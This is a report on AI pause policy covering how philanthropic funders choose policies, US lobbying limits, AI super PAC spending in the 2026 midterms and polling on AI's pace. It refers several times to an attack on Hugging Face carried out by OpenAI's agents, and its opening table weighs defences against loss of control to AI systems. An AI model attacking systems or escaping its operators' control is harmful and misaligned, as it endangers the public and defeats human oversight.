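| Cyberattack on critical systems | Early access, fast repairs, separate networks and backups | Well where operators act quickly, otherwise partly |
| Concentration of power | Independent courts, a free press and rival AI suppliers | Partly, and only before one group controls them |
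| Loss of control to a system of limited ability | Network security, monitoring and synthesis screening | Partly |
| Loss of control to a system more capable than its opponents | The same defences, which may delay it | Hardly at all |

Synthesis screening counts as a defence against loss of control because an AI system trying to obtain a pathogen would have to get someone to make it. Such obstacles matter most while a system is only slightly beyond its operators' control, when a few days' delay might give them enough time to switch it off.

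## How philanthropic funders decide which policies get attention

Charities and think tanks do much of the work of developing policies such as audit laws and pause treaties before legislators vote on them. Most organisations that advertise AI safety jobs on the 80,000 Hours careers site rely largely on grants, according to the site's *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Funders' views about which policies are worth developing therefore affect which ones reach legislators.

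### From a donor's belief to a bill

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publishes enough about its methods for outsiders to follow how it decides what to fund. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works through Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

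Funders start by choosing a problem. Tuna told Forbes India that she looks at how many people a problem affects, how few others are working on it, and whether philanthropy could make real progress. A pause scores well on the first two, but a donor who thinks no government would agree to one will score it lower on the third, however much it would reduce the risk.

Coefficient Giving then invites applications. For its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, applicants first filled in a form that took about an hour. Staff judged it mainly on the plan for reducing catastrophic risk and the applicant's record and strategic judgment. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, which a staff member investigated. The investigator can also change the idea, which *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes as "creative steering and reshaping". That piece also describes cases where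 Coefficient sees a gap and creates a new organisation to fill it.

Some grants pay for research, and others pay to train people for jobs in government. Coefficient Giving also hires people from government. According to its staff profiles *Michael Brownlie* and *Zachary Atran*, its head of government relations was chief of staff to a US senator, and one of its AI policy advisers came from Ted Lieu's office. People with such experience know what a congressional office can use. The adviser joined Coefficient in March 2026, more than three months before Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, so his move is not evidence that Coefficient shaped the bill.

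The last product is a text that a legislator can introduce. Having one ready lets a legislator act while an event is still in the news. Lieu had a draft of his bill before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and he introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible.

| Step | How a policy can drop out |
|---|---|
| Choice of problem | The donor thinks nobody could get it adopted |
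| Call for proposals | The funder doesn't list it, so few people apply |
| Grant review | The applicants lack a record, or no investigator has time |
| Training | Nobody in a legislator's office understands it |
| Drafting | It remains a slogan, with no definitions, agency or penalties |
| Lobbying | The charity that wrote it can't afford to press for a vote within the legal limits |

Policy ideas that are dropped before anyone applies for funding are the hardest to detect. If nobody applies to design an AI pause because they assume the funder isn't interested, there is no rejected application to count.

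### What US tax law allows

Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, whose donors can deduct their gifts, may lobby only within limits. Those that choose a limit based on spending may use 20% of their first $500,000 for lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with the total capped at $1 million a year. A think tank that spends $2 million a year could put $250,000 into lobbying, but only a quarter of that, $62,500, could go to urging the public to contact legislators. Because of the cap, a charity that spends $50 million a year could put only 2% of its budget into lobbying.

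Private foundations such as Good Ventures owe a 20% tax on any money they spend on lobbying, so in practice they avoid lobbying. They can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as they don't earmark the money for lobbying.

Lobbying here means only telling legislators or their staff what to think of specific legislation, or urging the public to do so. A think tank may publish a study that favours a bill if the study gives readers enough facts to judge for themselves and doesn't directly urge them to act. Asking an agency to change its rules isn't lobbying either. A treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representatives start negotiating it. No negotiations on a pause treaty have begun, so charities are currently freer to promote one than to promote a bill in Congress.

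These rules favour detailed reports over campaigns. This disadvantages a pause more than an audit law, because a measure that costs large companies a lot probably needs more public pressure to pass.

Donors who want to fund lobbying without a cap can give to a 501(c)(4) organisation, but they can't deduct the gift. Coefficient also has some freedom to lobby. Its US staff typically work for a company that is not a 501(c)(3), according to Coefficient Giving's *Partnerships Associate*, and Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's efforts to influence AI developers include lobbying.

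### Coefficient's sums and priorities

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient's president, Emily Oehlsen, expected more than $1 billion in 2026. August alone accounted for $352 million. These totals don't separate out policy work, so they don't show how much its funding has grown.

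The governance call covered six subjects:

- technical tools for governance, such as ways to control computing power
- detailed government policy
- policies for frontier developers
- international governance
- law, including liability
- strategic analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe

Work on verifying a pause could fit under Coefficient's technical or international heading, though Coefficient did not list a pause as a subject. It excluded governance work that wasn't likely to matter much for global catastrophic risk. First grants were usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year.

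The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient decided to have more of its staff look for critical gaps themselves. Fewer ideas now arrive from outside, so its own view of what is feasible matters more.

Much of that judgment now falls to Caleb Watney, whom Coefficient Giving named its first managing director of public policy in July. He previously helped run the Institute for Progress, the think tank that produced several estimates of America's computing lead. In Coefficient's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he says philanthropy should make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them. He oversees US AI policy, while a separate team under Luke Muehlhauser handles international policy, so a pause treaty would need work from both.

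In November 2025, Coefficient made one of its largest grants, giving $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following July, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, as saying that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

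### Other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its method, the S-process, each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good additional money would do. The evaluators then take turns giving to whichever applicant they value most at that point. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) describes a new platform that uses the same method for several donors and was expected to give about $20 million in its first round.

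The S-process can fund groups that most evaluators reject. Suppose six evaluators control equal sums, and five think a group advocating an AI pause is worthless while one thinks it is the best applicant. A majority vote would give the group nothing, but under the S-process it could receive most of its one supporter's share.

The Future of Life Institute makes grants and runs campaigns. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021, which made it far less dependent on other donors. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people on where to give. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) reports that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

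The OpenAI Foundation could become larger than all of them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company and pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience. Anthropic plans a public benefit fund, and all seven of its founders promised in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*. The founders' gifts and a company fund could affect policy differently. A group that audits Anthropic would have good reason to refuse the company's money, but might accept a former employee's through an independent intermediary.

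Funders of general AI governance give much smaller sums. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American philanthropy, announced $10 million in exploratory grants for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It emphasises protecting critical infrastructure and avoiding technological surprise (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). Its grantees range from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, to Sentinel Bio, which works on DNA screening. The European AI & Society Fund concentrates on rights, such as protection from discrimination and biometric surveillance. It has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

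| Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged | Health and AI resilience |
| Coefficient Giving | $160 million | Resolution, a new alignment research group |
| Coefficient Giving | $68 million over three years | Epoch AI, which measures AI progress |
| Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Redwood Research |
| Donors using Lightcone Commons | About $20 million expected in the first round | Projects chosen by the S-process |
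| European AI & Society Fund | €13.6 million since 2020 | Groups that defend rights and the public interest |
| Hewlett Foundation | $10 million | Security of emerging technologies |

Coefficient's grant to Redwood was more than three times Hewlett's whole exploratory round. But the larger sums go mostly to research, so existential-risk funders may not outspend others on policy to the same degree.

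### What funders have said about a pause

The Future of Life Institute has the clearest position. It organised the 2023 letter, signed by Tallinn, that called for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

The institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also back Encode AI, according to The Stanford Review. Encode gave organisational support to the July 2026 letter in which employees of frontier developers asked for the means to slow down. Their backing is weaker evidence of support for a pause, because the letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown and funding an organisation doesn't mean endorsing every campaign it joins.

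Coefficient's position on a pause is unclear. Tuna told Forbes India that managing the risks requires "coordination across companies and across countries", which could mean a pause but could also mean shared testing standards. Neither Oehlsen's update nor the announcement of Watney's job mentions a pause. The Institute for Progress, which Coefficient supported from its early days, has urged the US government to prepare a plan for verifying a pause, but Coefficient may not have paid for that work.

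None of this shows that Coefficient opposes a pause. There appears to be no published case in which it rejected a pause proposal and gave its reasons. Such a case would be hard to find because Coefficient said it would usually give no feedback on first-stage applications, so a rejected applicant might not know whether the problem was the topic, the plan or the budget. Coefficient could settle the question by inviting proposals on a verified pause, or by publishing how many it has received and funded.

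Longview and the OpenAI Foundation don't appear to have taken a public position on a pause either. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) notes that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has recently warned about the danger, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. His views aren't the foundation's policy, though. Hewlett and the European fund don't include a pause among their stated priorities, but they mostly work on other problems.

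### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Roughly four fifths of the money across all its causes therefore came from the couple who fund Good Ventures. If they changed their minds about AI, many organisations would have few other sources of funding.

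This concentration of funding also affects the evidence used to choose between policies. Coefficient has funded the Forecasting Research Institute, which estimates the risk of catastrophe, Epoch AI, which measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, and the Institute for Progress, which compares the two countries' computing power. According to The Stanford Review, Coefficient provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's money. Coefficient also commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey of policy goals. Its funding doesn't make the results wrong, and the Forecasting Research Institute published superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI, which weakens the case for Coefficient's own spending. But other funders should pay for some replications, because researchers who share a funder may avoid the same awkward questions.

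Critics also object that so few people hold this power. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that American taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar that the very rich give to charity, so the public helps pay for priorities it didn't choose. In the Smith interview, Berger answers that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical case but no majority or market behind them. This is a good defence of paying for research into an unpopular idea, but a weaker defence of paying to get the idea into law, where the majority has a stronger claim to decide.

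Some critics see a conspiracy, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump. He calls organisations linked to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, argues that the movement planned the slowdown campaign around the Hugging Face attack. The newspaper documents many shared funders, jobs and friendships, and found that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, 18 minutes before he announced his departure online.

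The timing suggests that Coxon arranged his publicity in advance, but not that a funder directed him. The newspaper also treats Lieu's bill as a direct response to the attack, although his draft predates the attack's disclosure. The links are better evidence of a small field in which people know each other than of central control.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety groups in China have almost no philanthropic money, although the country has more than 500 billionaires. Chinese law places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which discourages donors from supporting independent policy work. American donors can fund several rival designs for a pause in AI development, but Chinese researchers would mostly need the state's approval to work on one.

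### Donors whose wealth depends on AI shares

In 2021, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round, which Tallinn led. The stake he holds with his wife, Tuna, was worth about $500 million in November 2025, a little over 2% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's fortune and Good Ventures combined. The couple had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna told Forbes India.

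The move prevents the donors from spending the gains on themselves, but a rise in Anthropic's value still increases what they can give away. There are also personal connections, since Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation. The concern is most serious when a grantee investigates one of these companies, as Redwood did with OpenAI. Publishing the donors' holdings alongside such reports would let readers judge for themselves.

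This dependence will probably grow. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and OpenAI plans to follow. Smith cites an estimate that the two listings could create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to about $37 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

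Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, holds 60% of it in AI shares and gives away a tenth of its assets each year. If AI shares fell by 80%, the foundation would lose $4.8 billion and its annual giving would drop from $1 billion to $520 million. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely such a fall was within two years. One quoted Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

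Another of Chen's respondents replied that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding is less useful if AI has stalled. That is true if the technology disappoints, but not if a pause causes the crash, because shares would then fall just when researchers need money to use the extra time and inspectors need equipment. Funders who take a pause seriously should sell some AI shares beforehand or set aside the full cost of multi-year grants.

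Donors with AI wealth also have a financial reason to prefer policies that let AI companies keep growing, but this doesn't determine what they support. Dario Amodei called for slower development two months before his company's listing, and Coxon has pledged to donate his Anthropic equity, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. How these donors act over the next few years will be better evidence of the incentive's influence than their pledges or suspicion about their motives.

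### Shared assumptions and respectable proposals

Coefficient told applicants that familiarity with its outlook would probably improve their chances, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Even so, an applicant who already thinks like the funder will find it easier to write a convincing plan.

Lack of time strengthens this tendency. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) says that as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he had too many applications to investigate them all seriously, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He thinks the opportunities that are easiest to explain usually get funded first. He advises donors to look for good projects that they understand from personal knowledge but that large funders would find hard to assess.

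In the governance call, Coefficient also favoured established proposals by preferring researchers who had a track record and worked with an established institution, and by discouraging new organisations with broad aims. A think tank proposing improvements to incident reports fits these criteria much better than three engineers who want to design an inspection system for a hypothetical treaty. A commenter in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* suspects that Moskovitz avoids causes that would look bad to influential Democrats, but offers no evidence.

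Funders reply that good proposals were scarce. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said a staff shortage had limited its giving, but that he and his colleagues had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Coefficient has since become bolder. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Its Project Tailwind offers founders up to $20 million to build a new organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

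These examples count against the charge of timidity much more in research than in policy, because almost all the bold grants are technical. Caution may be justified in politics, where a funder that backs an extreme demand can alienate moderate legislators and damage its other grantees. This risk belongs in the *s* term of the formula, but a funder should assess it for each proposal, since a confidential study of how to inspect data centres carries much less political risk than a public campaign.

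### How a belief about feasibility can fulfil itself

In the worked example, the audit campaign reduced the risk by more (0.043 points) than the treaty campaign, because it raised its policy's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points and the treaty campaign raised its policy's chance by only one. But a treaty's chance of adoption depends partly on whether anyone has drafted it, tested the inspection equipment and trained negotiators.

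Suppose this groundwork costs as much as one campaign, and a later treaty campaign would then add four points instead of one. A funder who can afford two campaigns could instead pay for two rounds of work on audits. The second round would probably achieve less than the first, so assume it adds five points.

| | Two audit campaigns | Groundwork, then a treaty campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance that the policy is in force | 15% | 4% |
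| Risk reduction once in force | 0.43 percentage points | 2.28 percentage points |
| Expected risk reduction, before *s* | 0.065 percentage points | 0.091 percentage points |

On these invented numbers, the treaty is the better investment over two rounds, but a funder that compares only the next grant will choose audits every time. Nobody does the groundwork for the treaty, so it stays at one point. The funder's low estimate of the treaty then looks correct each year, partly because the funder keeps choosing audits.

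The groundwork might also fail, in which case the funder could still spend the second sum on an audit campaign and get 0.043 points. Given that fallback, groundwork is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 45%.

If the groundwork for a policy needs money from three funders, each may correctly conclude that its own grant would achieve nothing unless the others also give, so the work may go unfunded. A shared platform such as Lightcone Commons could help, because funders can see one another's interest before they commit.

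Berger describes a similar difficulty in his letter. Coefficient has usually compared what the next dollar would achieve in different places, but many of its best grants became possible only after staff had found a founder or helped create an organisation. He gives housing as an example. In the 2010s almost nobody was organising for looser building rules in California, and a few small grants made Coefficient the movement's biggest funder. In 2025 California passed a law that should allow many thousands of new homes. A funder in 2015 that considered only the chance of passing such a law might have given nothing.

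Housing is a success that Coefficient chose to publicise, and it didn't require agreement between two rival powers. No grant can make the Chinese or US government want a pause. The 2023 letter drew a lot of attention but didn't produce a pause, so publicity alone isn't enough. Some policies are infeasible for reasons that money can't change, and a funder that ignores this will waste its grants.

A funder can reduce the problem by estimating, before it decides, both the chance that a policy will be adopted with present knowledge and the chance after a stated amount of groundwork. For example, one of Coefficient's usual first grants, of up to $2 million a year, could pay lawyers and engineers to draft inspection rules and try them in a data centre. If officials in both countries then said that verification had never been their main objection, the funder would have a much better reason to keep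 its estimate low.

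## Money and advocacy for and against a slowdown

A foundation can pay lawyers to draft a treaty, but legislators have little reason to take it up unless someone presses them to. Several small groups now press for a pause or for a ban on superintelligence. Two much richer political networks spent a total of about $117 million on the November 2026 midterm elections. They fought over how strictly to regulate AI and whether the federal government or the states should do it, but neither asked voters to support or oppose a pause.

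### What the campaign groups ask for

| Group | What it wants | How it campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty that pauses training of the most powerful systems | Protests and volunteers |
| ControlAI | A legal ban on developing superintelligence until security measures and international agreements are in place | Briefings for legislators |
| MIRI | A treaty that halts training above 10^24 operations | Research, a popular book and meetings with legislators |
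| Encode AI | Safety laws and the means to slow development | Lobbying, and support for the employees' letter of July 2026 |
| Irreplaceable | A pause, and public control of AI | Student walkouts |

ControlAI treats its proposed ban as one of several steps. In *For Strategic Partners*, it also asks governments to acknowledge the extinction risk publicly and prepare for it as they do for pandemics. It wants compulsory kill switches, tested in drills, and restrictions on AI that can build other AI.

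Campaigners disagree about whether a company or country should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes demanding unilateral halts. He argues that if the pause never comes, such demands will have driven the most careful companies and employees out of the AI race. thezvi replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who resign and raise the alarm obviously have an effect.

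The groups' finances are hard to compare because American charities publish their income and spending but don't have to name their donors. Encode's support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute is public, but Irreplaceable, which started on 28 August 2026, names no donors, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen colleges each, for walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Nine organisers could cover that many colleges for $18,000 a week, far less than election spending.

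These groups had few active supporters before the summer. A March protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but a campaign open to anyone can lose moderate allies because of one person it doesn't control.

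### Who pays for the two political networks

Most of the election money passed through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on federal races if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). But they can take money from non-profits that keep their donors secret, so the filings don't always identify the original donors.

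Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation that would replace state laws. Public First, which started later, supports candidates who want stricter oversight, and Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Anthropic's share later grew to about half of the $80 million the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

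| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million by the end of 2025, by its own count | $80 million by autumn 2026 |
| Largest named donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
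| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

The spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races.

The groups' own totals don't fully match the filings. Leading the Future's main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly, so the rest of the $125 million must be pledges or money held by affiliates. One affiliate, Build American AI, is a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to an analysis of FEC records by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million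 backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News). If the two counts are comparable, that leaves about $23 million for Public First, far less than the $63 million it claims. Its total may include issue advertising and gifts to other committees, such as the $3 million it gave to one supporting Scott Wiener in California.

Both networks have donors with a commercial interest in the outcome. A single light federal standard would save OpenAI and Andreessen's other investments from following several sets of state rules. Stricter rules could help Anthropic if its rivals found them harder to meet. Both companies say they are independent of the political groups, but *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global policy helped conceive Leading the Future. Public First has received millions of dollars from donors whose names aren't public.

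### What the money bought

The win rates, 85% for Leading the Future and 59% for Public First, are weak evidence of how much the spending helped. Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. It lost most of its competitive races, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported, citing WIRED. In South Carolina it backed Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Reports of spending on her race range from $2 million to $4.8 million, partly because some include a linked committee's spending.

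Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary after Leading the Future made him its main target. His loss is often cited as proof of the industry's power, but Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him, so the result doesn't suggest that the bigger spender wins. The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would give no more.

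Winning with a group's help doesn't commit a politician to its policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds in Florida, and he later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Many voters also didn't know what the advertisements were for, so liking the message didn't mean endorsing a view on AI. Leading the Future chose to talk about jobs and immigration instead of AI, and Public First's network praised one Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies.

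Both networks mostly withdrew after the primaries. The Intercept found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats won in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere partly by campaigning against data centres. Elon Musk spent more than $400 million, mostly for Republicans, who still lost nearly every statewide race in Texas. National anger at the governing party probably mattered more than anything either AI network did.

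Industry donors who want to stop a law may still succeed even if most of the candidates they oppose win, because a bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate and 41 senators can block it. Supporters of a pause need a broad coalition and a president who will sign the bill.

### The Stanford Review's charge

In October 2026, The Stanford Review accused people connected to effective altruism of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. It based the accusation on a sequence of events that began with the Hugging Face attack and Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill, continued with the employees' letter and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and ended with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's September essay.

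Many of the shared funders and jobs it lists are real. One founder of Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise the letter, also gave money to a super PAC in Public First's network. But some details are wrong or mean less than the article implies:

- Lieu used the attack to promote his bill, but he had drafted the bill before anyone disclosed the attack.
- It links Guidelight's other leader to the FTX Future Fund through his job at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. The fund collapsed in 2022, so he joined Longview long after its grant.
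- It notes that Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Jay Obernolte's campaign and second among Lieu's. Companies can't legally give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings combine gifts from employees and the company's political committee.
- It says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. He co-founded it, but the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its president.

These ties are weak evidence of a plan because they would probably exist without one. If, for example, 90% of AI safety non-profits have some link to effective altruism, the chance that all four organisations behind the letter and the investigation would have one without any coordination is about 66% (0.9^4). Finding all four links would therefore multiply the odds of a plan by at most about 1.5.

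The evidence on Coxon's resignation is stronger. His account on X was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted his announcement within 15 minutes. One belonged to Encode's general counsel and another to Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The people who reposted it very probably knew in advance. But campaigners for most causes would prepare publicity for a resignation, and doing so falls well short of showing that a network planned the whole sequence for some hidden purpose.

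The larger claim is also hard to reconcile with the role of people outside the network. The sequence began with an attack by OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, although OpenAI's president had funded Leading the Future and Musk was supporting Republicans. Messages in which funders assigned tasks before July, or grants tied to particular steps in the sequence, would be good evidence of a plan, but the Review includes neither.

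Its article includes no replies from the people it names. The closest thing to an answer came in November, when Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded to general criticism of the movement. According to Khaleej Times, he told AFP that people sometimes genuinely misunderstand the movement's ideas and that AI receives much less of its money than global health does. Others in the movement stressed that it has no leader, but this doesn't fully answer the charge because a movement can coordinate without one.

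By the same standard, the evidence that the industry coordinated is stronger, mainly because the industry announced it. Leading the Future openly copied a cryptocurrency super PAC, hired one of that group's former spokespeople, and said how much it intended to spend. Public First was equally open about its aims. Secrecy is a problem on both sides where non-profits conceal their donors, including at Irreplaceable, whose links to the non-profit Center for AI Safety were revealed by the press and an online post.

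### What Americans say about the pace of AI

A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October 2026, asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that 64% chose "too fast", including half of Republicans and about three quarters of Democrats. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

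Large majorities had said similar things well before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Independent polls from before the attack include Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and one by YouGov in May (2026).

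| Pollster | Date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for the policy institute | 18–21 July 2023 | Whether to slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025 | How to govern advanced AI | Just under two thirds for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe |
| Pew | 17–23 February 2026 | How quickly AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
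| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | How quickly AI is advancing | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026 | How fast AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The incidents don't seem to have increased the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. Pew found 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. Unlike AP-NORC, Pew let people say they weren't sure, and without those people its figure would be 75%. Because the questions were worded differently, we can't tell whether opinion fell.

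The word "fast" also covers many different worries. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to a self-driving truck. In July, FAI's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) found that voters worried more about economic disruption than about AI escaping control. Someone who fears unemployment might prefer retraining or a tax on automation to a treaty with China.

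### Why wide support may not move policy

A politician has more reason to fear voters who would switch sides over an issue than voters who only hold an opinion on it. Suppose 64% of voters want slower AI and 3% of them would change their vote to get it, while 1% of the remaining 36% would change theirs to prevent it. A candidate who supports a slowdown then gains about 1.6 percentage points, which matters in a close race but not in a safe seat. If the 3% rises to 6%, the gain more than doubles to about 3.5 points, even though the share of voters who want slower AI is still 64%.

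There is some evidence that incidents raised AI's priority in this way. According to the blogger thezvi, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters grew as much in one week after Coxon's resignation as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In a survey that ended on 4 October, half of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, while 74% were very concerned about petrol and energy prices (Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026)).

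About four in ten Americans also trust neither party on AI. A voter who wants a slowdown but sees no difference between the candidates on it will vote based on other issues.

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Some accounts of the poll say that the question also covered AI. These figures may overstate the issue's priority, because people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it. The same voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy higher.

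People who oppose data centres also mostly do so for reasons other than the dangers of AI. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of adults opposed a data centre in their community. When asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher bills. Only 13% expressed a broader distrust of AI and its makers. A company could satisfy many of these voters by building somewhere else, which would not reduce existential risk.

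The incidents had a clearer effect on legislators. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, used to struggle to get their attention. After Coxon's resignation, about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with one, and they asked how much time was left and what they should do. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, where one senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. Legislators had shown much less interest in response to polls alone since 2023, though a question at a hearing may never lead to a law.

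### How far money, events and arguments explain the change

The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation best explain why politicians began to discuss pausing in 2026. Public opinion can't explain the timing, because most Americans already wanted slower AI in 2023. Money doesn't explain it well either. Philanthropists had funded AI safety groups for years, and Public First spent heavily on primaries in the spring, yet the March protest drew at most a couple of hundred people and few legislators wanted meetings. Protest turnout and legislators' interest both rose within weeks of the attack and the resignation.

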